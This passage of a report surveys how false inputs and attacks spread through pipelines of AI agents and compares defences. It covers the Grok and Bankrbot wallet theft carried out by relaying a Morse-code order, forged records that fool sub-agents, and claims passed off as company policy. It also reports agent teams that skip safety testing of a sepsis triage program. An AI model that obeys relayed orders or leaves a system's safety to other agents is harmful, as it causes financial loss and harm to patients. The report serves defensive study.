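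An attacker could put a prompt injection in one of those fields, instructing the model to treat the activity as routine. The attacker could also use information injection, generating a series of failed logins that resembles a break-in, which might lead the model to disable an innocent employee's account.

Whether a wrong summary leads to an action depends on what the operator has connected to the model. Suppose hostile entries produce a wrong summary in 60% of trials, and a separate response program disables an account in response to a third of those summaries because the rest fail its rules. The attack success rate is 60% if success means a wrong summary, but 20% if it means a disabled account. An experiment that measures only the summaries therefore can't establish how often users would lose access.

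The lower figure is reassuring only if the attacker wants to cause a block. An intruder who wants to stay hidden needs the model to leave one event out of its summary, so that the response program has nothing to act on. That attack succeeds once the summary omits the event, but a test that counted only harmful actions would record the attack as failed.

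## What happens when one AI agent obeys another's output?

On 4 May 2026, a thief took digital tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 by getting one AI system to post a message that another treated as a payment order. The first system was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users publicly on the social network X. The second was Bankrbot, which trades and sends cryptocurrency when people ask it to in ordinary posts on X.

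### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok to name a new token, and Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB. The user had Bankrbot create the token. Grok's account counted as the token's creator, so it earned a share of the trading fees (Peaster, 2025, *The Bankr $DRB Surge*). Within three days the token had a market value of $38 million.

Later on 7 March, a user manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ether of those fees. The co-founder of Bankr, the company behind the bot, then announced that Bankrbot would stop responding to Grok to protect future fees. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) gives a different reason, that people had created 17 tokens through Grok's replies.

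The block would have prevented the May 2026 theft. But Bankr had since rewritten its agent without the block, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

### From a gift to a transfer

Bankr automatically opens a wallet for every X account that uses its service, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet, according to a company statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Nobody at xAI managed Grok's wallet. Bankrbot executed instructions in Grok's public replies, and anyone on X can prompt Grok to reply.

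The thief first sent the wallet a membership token for Bankr's club of frequent users. BeInCrypto reports that this switched on the agent's full set of transfer tools. A stranger could therefore widen the wallet's permissions without approval from anyone at xAI or Bankr.

The thief then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the plain English text, which included a tag for Bankrbot and a request to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the thief's address. CryptoSlate reconstructed this sequence from other people's posts because the thief had deleted the original message.

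The transfer is recorded on Base, the public blockchain that Bankr used. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* places it in block 45,543,997 and values the tokens at about $174,000. The thief moved them to a second wallet and quickly sold them. The thief's X account disappeared within minutes.

Bankr's founder said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the rest was a matter for discussion with DRB's holders. A group of those holders, the DRB Task Force, disputed this account. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the thief offered to return the 80% only after its members had found out his personal details. Recovery may therefore have depended on the thief being easy to identify.

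### Whose order was it?

Bankr blames prompt injection, but the term only loosely describes what Grok did. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user reportedly asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and relay it to Bankrbot. Decoding Morse code is harmless in itself, and money moved only because Bankrbot acted on the translation.

Bankrbot had correctly identified the account that posted the reply, but had not established who wanted the payment. The thief had no authority over the wallet, but Grok's account did, so Bankrbot treated the reply as authorization. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use its own powers on the outsider's behalf.

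As with the hacked Associated Press account, confirming the sender was not enough. A person reading the reply below the original post would probably have recognised it as a translation of somebody else's message.

After the theft, Bankr restored its block on Grok's account and made it stricter. It also drew attention to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. BeInCrypto describes these controls as new, but CryptoSlate reports that account owners already had them. The block protects only Grok's wallet. Any other AI account that answers strangers and has a Bankr wallet could have the same weakness unless its owner has turned on the switch.

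Bankr's help page *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24-hour period. At that rate, the thief would have needed 348 days to take $174,000. Either Bankr introduced the limits after the theft or they did not apply to Grok's wallet that day. Such a limit works even when both programs misinterpret a message, because it doesn't depend on what the message means.

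### A fooled worker and five aggregators

Grok passed on an order, but agents more often pass on findings. One agent reads documents and writes a report, and a second agent uses the report to make a decision. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested how an error spreads along such a chain.

Wang and Mannby used short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two people had designed an object. Because the facts were invented, no model could have learned them in training. An attacking agent argued for the wrong answer, a worker agent reported its conclusion, and an aggregator gave the final answer from the worker's report. The aggregator received neither the attacker's argument nor the passage. The researchers tried five models as the aggregator: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

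| What the aggregator received | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| A report from an honest worker | 0 of 780 |
| A report from a worker under attack | 751 of 780 |
| A report from a worker under attack, plus the original source | 0 of 780 |

The attack fooled the worker in 757 of the 780 trials, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of those. The aggregator had only the worker's report and no other source for the fact, so no model, however capable, would have had a basis for a different answer.

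In the last row, the workers' reports were still wrong, but all five aggregators overruled them every time once they had the source. However, the passages were short and had a clear answer. If the source is a thousand files, rereading it takes as much effort as the work the operator wanted to delegate.

### Cheap readers inside coding agents

Wang and Mannby also tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In both, the main agent can hand a search to a sub-agent that runs on a cheaper model. The researchers put forged records among genuine ones in a folder and left the correct record in place. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

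The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180 for two kinds of forgery: a note by a supposed senior archivist, and a set of five documents that supported one another. The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and the weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker sub-agent | Strong model with equally strong sub-agent |
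|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |

In the first three rows, delegation did no harm as long as the sub-agent was as strong as the main agent, and the errors came when a weaker model did the reading. An operator who tested only the strong model would have concluded the product was almost immune to these forgeries.

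Summaries that left out the warning signs may explain part of this. When Opus 5 read the five documents itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. The main agent gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports (22%) and after 54 of the 84 that left it out (64%). With the archivist's note, however, leaving out the signs made no significant difference.

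The paper's title overstates its results. With the five documents, Claude Code made 75 errors, compared with 136 for the weaker model alone, so the system was safer than its weakest agent. Strong models are not always safe either, since Codex's strong model accepted the five documents in more than half of the runs that had no sub-agent. When Wang and Mannby removed the two warning signs from another type of forgery, both strong models accepted it at least 175 times out of 180.

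The researchers also forced the main agents to delegate, by removing Claude Code's file tools and by telling Codex to delegate. In ordinary use, an agent could open the files itself. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent can answer most questions with one quick search.

Hidden instructions to the reader failed in every product that Wang and Mannby tried. The forgeries that worked contained no instructions and looked like records, so a defence against prompt injection would have done little to stop them.

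The channel also affected whether the main agent believed a false report. An identically worded report persuaded it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a fellow agent. The main agent seems to give extra weight to a report because it is a sub-agent's result.

### How an ordinary mistake becomes a conclusion

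A chain of agents can lose evidence even without an attacker. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied the kind of errors models make by accident, such as reporting the wrong figure. They planted the errors only so that they could follow each one.

Four agents built on GPT-4o-mini answered questions about companies' regulatory filings. A researcher agent extracted the figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures immediately after the researcher extracted them, most by 15–40%.

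In the paper's example, Boeing's costs of $63.1 billion are misstated as $71.2 billion. The analyst agent calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer agent attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the reviewer agent approves the reasoning. Checking the figure against the filing would have caught the error at the first step, but by the end someone would have to trace it back from an explanation about supply chains.

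When GPT-4o checked for errors without access to the filings, it flagged 72.0% of those in the first agent's output and 50.9% of those in the final report. A simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones caught 91.9% in the first agent's output and 67.1% in the final report. Some of this decline may be harmless, because a checker can't find an error the writer left out. In a separate test with agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final reports when nothing checked them.

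Checking the numbers after each of the first three agents reduced that share to 16.2%, while checking only the final report left it at 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the comparison was uneven, because the early checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only flag a problem. A final check that could send the report back would presumably have done better. All the checks also used the correct figures for comparison, which many operators lack.

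Repeating a check that uses the same evidence adds very little. Of the three checks that Singh and Pawar consider, the first alone caught 75.4% of errors, and all three together caught 76.9%, because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. This left 23.1% of errors uncaught, about twice the 11% that Singh and Pawar predict. They multiply the shares that the three checks missed (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106), which is right only if the checks miss errors independently.

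### Borrowed authority in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured accidents and attacks separately, using six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. In two frameworks the agents work in a chain, in two a manager agent directs the others, and in two every agent reads what the rest write.

To imitate an accident, researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in teams that included a reviewer. This is a severe test because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. A passing mistake in a conversation might spread less. In the two frameworks with a manager, the notice reached every agent when it was given to the manager, but only 10–16% when it was given to a worker.

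Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. If each message that repeats a false claim has a probability β of persuading the agent that receives it, and k agents repeat the claim, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For teams in which every agent reads the others, the estimated β was 0.37. One message therefore persuades an agent 37% of the time, and three persuade it 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). Agents rarely recovered, with an estimated chance of dropping the claim of at most 2.5% per round across all the fitted arrangements. The three messages contain no more evidence than one, because all three come from the same original claim. The debating team of trading agents had the same weakness.

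In the attack tests, the false claim arrived through ordinary messages. When stated plainly, it seldom reached the agents' final product, and the attack success rate was below 12% in nearly every test, with one exception at 47%. Xie and colleagues then presented the claim, still without evidence, as either approved company policy or an urgent security fix. This change raised the rate to 77–100% in five of the frameworks and to 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

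They also built a defence that sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends back any that conflict. It kept the false claim out of the final product in 89–94% of runs on average, depending on how strict it was, compared with 32% when the agents reviewed their own messages. Some results were weaker, including 58% for one framework at the setting that processed the least text. The strictest setting processed about four and a half times as much text for each safely completed task as self-review did.

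Most of the benefit came from blocking messages. With detection but no blocking, only 3.1% of final products were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Knight Capital's risk monitor had the same defect because it could not stop orders.

### Why agents in a team check less

A single agent often catches problems that a team of agents built on the same model lets through. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five Claude models with no attacker involved.

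In the main test, either a single agent or a team of agents (a manager and eight coders) wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

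The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's program did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, it was five points or less.

Each coder was responsible for one part of the program. The teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real patient records, and so less likely to discover how many cases it missed. Agents in teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave an emergency to the others. The agents were not disobeying anyone. Developers train them to keep to their assigned task, and none was assigned to make sure the whole program was safe.

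To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it. A single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they account for 84% of it. This is still a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign teams to run the tests.

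The evidence is weaker from a second programming task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Teams again tended to do worse, but the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

An attacker could benefit from the same habit, because a forged record that a single agent would have investigated may pass through nine agents if each leaves the investigation to another. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this, but Xie and colleagues' results with reviewers are consistent with it.

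Adding reviewers to the sepsis team did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system did not close it either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one coder the job of meeting them, with permission to change any file.

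## Which checks between output and action work?

Making one agent responsible for a whole system guards against carelessness, but an attacker may still fool that agent. Operators can therefore add checks that don't depend on any agent's judgment. They can test information before the agents receive it, test an action before it takes effect, or stop the whole system when something looks wrong.

| Check | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
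|---|---|---|---|
| Signed source | Forged senders, altered messages | False reports from a genuine sender | Losing sources that don't sign |
| Agreement among feeds | An error or attack on one feed | Feeds that copy one another | Waiting for a second source |
| Text filter | Clumsy fakes | Fakes written like real news | Many false alarms |
| Size limit | Very large or repeated mistakes | Normal-looking actions based on lies | Blocking some large genuine orders |
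| Delay | Errors that someone finds in time | Errors that nobody looks for | Acting late on true information |
| Separate authorisation | Actions outside an agent's permissions | Permitted actions taken for false reasons | Writing and updating the permissions |
| Human approval | Errors that are obvious on the screen | Errors hidden in earlier steps | Time and fatigue |
| Trading halt | Sudden price swings | Small or slow price changes | Stopping genuine trades |
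| Shutdown switch | Further harm | Harm already done | Leaving work half finished |

### Signatures and agreement among sources

If publishers digitally signed their headlines, as authorities sign emergency alerts, an attacker who intercepted the feed could not swap in Cyrillic letters unnoticed. But a signed message can still be false, as Hawaii's missile alert was. An operator who accepts only signed sources also loses most of the open internet, where a trading agent may find news first.

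Another check is to wait until two of three sources report the same thing. Suppose each source is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If two of them copy the third, the rate stays at 1%. News outlets copied one another during the rally over false tariff news in April 2025.

For measurements, the median is harder to falsify than the average. In the earlier rainfall example, four gauges should each have shown 95, and blocking one reduced the average to 71, while the median would have stayed at 95. But blocking a second gauge would have cut the median to 47.5, so it protects against only one blocked gauge in four. The median also misses a real cloudburst over a single gauge.

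### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one news item in 1,000 is false, and a filter catches 90% of the false items but also flags 5% of the true ones. The table shows what happens to 100,000 items.

| | False items | True items |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |
| Let through | 10 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Of the 5,085 flagged stories, 90 (1.8%) are false, so a person who checked them all would read about 55 true stories for every false one.

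Catching all 100 false items would raise the share of correct alarms to only 2.0%. Flagging fewer true items would help much more. If the filter flagged 0.5% of them instead of 5%, about 15% of its alarms would be correct. A second check on the flagged items would also help, provided it used different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would flag 81 false items and about 250 true ones, so 24% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but 19 false items would get through instead of 10.

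A filter with so many false alarms can still be worth using if the response to an alarm is cheap. Suppose each item triggers a trade, and trading on a false item loses $10,000. Stopping 90 such trades saves $900,000. If the operator holds each flagged trade for five minutes to look for confirmation, at an average cost of $100, the false alarms cost about $500,000. If the operator instead cancels flagged trades, losing an average profit of $300 on each true item, the false alarms cost about $1.5 million. Holding every trade for five minutes would cost about $10 million and save at most $1 million.

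All of this assumes that somebody or something uses the five minutes to check the story.

### Detecting an attack by how it spreads

A detector can also examine how agents influence one another, instead of judging whether each message looks suspicious. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this while a team of agents is working. After each turn, for every pair of agents, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict what the second does next, beyond what the second agent's own history would predict. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and the way agents carry out tasks.

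The program combines these estimates into a matrix with a row and a column for each agent. From the matrix it calculates λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence in the team, and then the gap between them:

gap = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

In ordinary teamwork one pattern dominates, so the gap stays wide. As an attack spreads, more agents reinforce one another and the second pattern catches up. For example, if λ₁ rises from 10 to 12 while λ₂ rises from 2 to 9, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.25. The program goes on watch when influence grows and the gap narrows. It raises an alarm if these warning signs persist over several turns, or if a strong enough path connects the agents and the change is either abrupt or spread across several channels.

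Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in four software frameworks for agent teams. They compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the framework AutoGen, CASPIAN caught 87% of attacks. Three filters that examine message text caught 28–36%, and a language model that read the complete record afterwards caught 71%. CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks within five turns and added less than 1% to the running time.

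These are strong results, but more than three-quarters of the test scenarios were attacks. By the earlier arithmetic, if only one run in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. The program also needs detailed logs. It caught 79% of attacks across all the tests, but 61% when it could use only messages. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their methods to avoid it.

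The program measures how much influence a story has, not whether it is true. Real breaking news might also spread quickly through a team, and a false story that fools a single trading agent may not spread at all.

### Authorisation that an agent cannot forge

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a check placed just before the action. They built a chain with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviews each request, and an executor that can change a database of emails. They gave it 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

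In the main attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe task. They then added two tests between the validator and the database. The first required a signed, single-use token valid for one task. The second compared the action, and the data it would affect, with a separate list of permissions. With both tests in place, none of the unsafe tasks went through in three rounds of trials, although the validator had approved them all.

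The attacker in these trials also had the secret key for signing tokens. The researchers tried each test alone to find out which one was responsible.

| Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Permission list only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token failed because the attacker had the key and could sign false approvals. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the key approved an action, and that action may still not be allowed. The token could still stop an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that.

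The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the fake validator approved everything by design, and the first permission list came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. A second list, written without those labels, also stopped every unsafe task, but the same team wrote both the list and the tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a separate check can contain a compromised agent, but it doesn't show how easily a company could write a correct list for thousands of different actions.

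In another attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a fake approval. No unsafe task went through, even without the extra tests, but the fake approval led the validator to block 49–59% of the safe tasks. Adding an agent that removed claims of prior approval before the validator read them reduced this to 7%. The fake approval was conspicuous, so a subtler one might be harder to remove.

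A permission list that allowed transfers only to known addresses could have prevented the theft from Grok's wallet. A permission list would not stop a trading agent from selling shares in response to a false report of an arrest, because the agent's owner allows it to sell shares.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created orders to sell $444 billion. No AI or attacker was involved. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) show in unusual detail which checks worked.

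The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then looked at a field that normally displays the total value, but its price feed was unavailable. The software used a default price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

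A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all at once. One soft warning should have shown the total value of the orders, but it could not because the price feed was missing. A final box showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

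| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Orders created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks worked on the orders they covered, but each applied to only one company's shares at a time, and the limit of $2 billion per order was far too high. Citigroup had no hard block in London on the total value of a group of orders, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA found that such a block would have prevented the whole incident.

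Slow trading limited the damage because the trading program was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. In 14 minutes it executed less than 1% of the orders it had received. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell about 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup's monitoring teams did not stop the sales. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. While prices fell, that desk called colleagues and searched news services to find out why. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it should have shown. The team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

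The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking a colleague's work in a separate risk system. That system showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares where the trader expected a large holding. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders.

Citigroup had also loosened an automatic control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 the firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistake. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following a trade through all of them.

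### What happens when people approve an agent's actions?

AI agents can make approval harder because the evidence of an attack may be several steps before the request for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the request doesn't show what is in the file.

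Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's original limits and full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
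| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last screen stated, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from individual invoice lines. Giving people more evidence produced most of the improvement. The further gain from organising the evidence could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each screen. People are also likely to become less careful when unsafe requests are rare, as they usually are outside an experiment.

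A program that automatically blocks actions did better in a separate test with two small language models. It tracked which data had gone into each file and stopped actions that broke the user's limits. This reduced the share of attacks that caused an unsafe action from 43% to 5% for one model and from 48% to 6% for the other. The program also blocked some legitimate work, so each model completed four fewer of the 120 safe tasks. When some of the logs were missing, the models completed only 77% of safe tasks, because the program blocked whatever it could not verify.

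Asking the user to approve every action is not enough to keep an agent within its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. One group was asked about every action and allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Of its 34 members, 12 let the assistant read their bank transactions. Another group could set rules in advance to allow or forbid whole types of action, but mostly chose "ask me" and allowed 60% of the extra actions. No attacker was involved, and people may have welcomed some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

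Deception is harder to notice when it comes through an assistant that people have chosen to use. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 303 participants in which only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Technical experts were often more easily fooled. Warnings in the experiment worked better when they interrupted people's work and were easy to verify. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent were often very sure of their work while missing hidden defects.

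Frequent requests also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watched an agent's output, ready to interrupt, reviewed its approval requests less closely. It recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely.

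### Trading halts that caused more halts

American exchanges introduced automatic halts for single stocks after the Flash Crash of 2010 and replaced them with price bands starting in 2013. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) explains how the bands work. A stock may trade only within a certain percentage of its average price over the previous five minutes. If the band is 5% and the average is $100, the stock cannot trade below $95. If orders stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

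Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a halt. This suggests that many halts interrupted a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, which is what they are for. But exchanges cancelled no fewer trades under the new system than under the one it replaced. (Exchanges cancel trades that took place at clearly mistaken prices.)

The system worked badly on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after heavy selling in Asia. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that hold many companies' shares and trade like a share themselves. At the opening, nearly half of the shares that such funds held had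 not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders could not easily work out what the funds were worth.

Narrow limits on the price at which trading could restart then slowed the recovery on NYSE Arca, the exchange where many funds are listed, and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but a lack of buyers pushes its price down to $40 and triggers a halt. If trading must restart within 5% of the last price, the fund can reopen at no more than $42. Buyers then push the price towards $50, and trading can stop again if the price hits the upper band.

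The fund industry body ICI said some halts that day came within a minute of trading starting or restarting. Financial Advisor reported that NYSE Arca had since proposed widening its limits.

A trading halt can protect against false news only if the price moves far enough to trigger it and the truth comes out before trading restarts.

### Shutdown switches

A shutdown switch lets an operator cancel waiting orders and block new ones without first finding the fault. Knight Capital could have limited its loss by disconnecting its router, and Citigroup's trader needed a way to cancel hundreds of orders on the first attempt. The switch must work even if the agent or trading program does not respond, so it should be in a separate system.

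Stopping a system can also cause problems. A firm that has bought one set of shares but not yet sold another may be left with a risk it never intended to take. An attacker who can trigger the switch with false alarms can shut down a healthy system. The switch can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment or a completed trade, so it works best with limits that keep losses small until somebody uses it.

### What do European rules require?

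Since January 2018, the European Union's RTS 6 rules have required several of these checks for professional algorithmic trading. Investment firms must test their trading programs, limit the price, value and number of their orders, and monitor trading in real time. They must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately in an emergency. The rules apply whether or not the programs use AI.

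The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and that helps them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs meant to make a model fail. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not share trading as such.

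Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amending law postponed both. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm VdA says the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

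## How can a coupling-depth audit be done on an agent pipeline?

Before choosing among these checks, an operator needs to know which routes through the system have no checks. A coupling-depth audit traces every route from an input that outsiders can influence to an action that is hard to undo. There appears to be no published standard under that name. The nearest match is AI Architect Academy's *Runaway Audit*, a nine-item course checklist covering a pipeline's depth, fan-out and retries. The procedure below combines established methods from safety engineering and software security with recent guidance on AI agents.

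1. Write down the losses to prevent and draw the pipeline.
2. List every consumer of each output, including outside firms.
3. Mark the inputs that outsiders can influence, the actions that are hard to undo, and the independent checks.
4. Trace every path from a marked input to a marked action.
5. Record each path's depth, fan-out, time to act and time to stop.
6. Test the paths with harmless marked inputs in a safe copy.
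7. Repeat the audit after each change.

### Counting the steps

The diagram has a box for each program and an arrow from each output to every program that acts on it. To find a path's coupling depth, the auditor works backwards from the action, counting automatic programs until the path reaches an independent check. If there is no such check, the count continues back to the outside input. A path with an independent check immediately before the action has a depth of 0.

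Suppose an investment firm has a news agent that reads public posts and news wires and summarises what they report about companies. An arrow runs from the news agent to a risk program, which turns each summary into a score from 0 to 100. Arrows run from the risk program to an order agent, which sells customers' shares in the company when the score passes 80, and to an alert program, which sends those customers a warning. The order agent also receives share prices directly and sells any stock that falls 15% in a day.

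A false post about an arrest passes through the news agent, the risk program and the order agent before the sale, so that path has a depth of 3. If an employee approves each sale after seeing only the risk program's score, the depth is still 3, because the employee has no separate evidence. A cap on losses doesn't reduce the depth either, because it limits the damage but doesn't verify the post. The auditor therefore records the cap separately.

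### Start with the losses

Safety engineers often begin with what could go wrong for people before they look at the system's parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work at MIT. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw how the parts of the system control one another, find the control actions that could cause a hazard, and work out why those actions might happen.

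A loss is anything of value that the people involved are unwilling to lose. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. At the investment firm, the loss is customers' money, and one hazard is that the firm sells shares because of an unconfirmed report. Reversing the hazard gives the design rule that the firm must not sell until somebody or something has confirmed the report. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and not naming individual components in them, because doing so too early can hide other causes.

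STPA suits these pipelines because it covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false signals when they unfolded. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes this as a fault in the process model, the controller's information about what it controls. A false news report causes the same kind of fault in the order agent.

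Acting at the wrong time or not acting at all can also be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types of hazardous control action, and the auditor can check the order agent for each one.

| Type | Example at the investment firm |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The order agent keeps the shares of a company that really is bankrupt |
| The action is unsafe | It sells because of an invented arrest |
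| The action is too early or too late | It sells before confirmation arrives |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps selling after the company has denied the report |

The auditor should also trace inputs that could prevent an expected action. These are easy to overlook because nothing happens at the end of the path. For example, an attacker might post false reassurance about a failing company to stop a firm from selling its shares.

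### Who uses each output?

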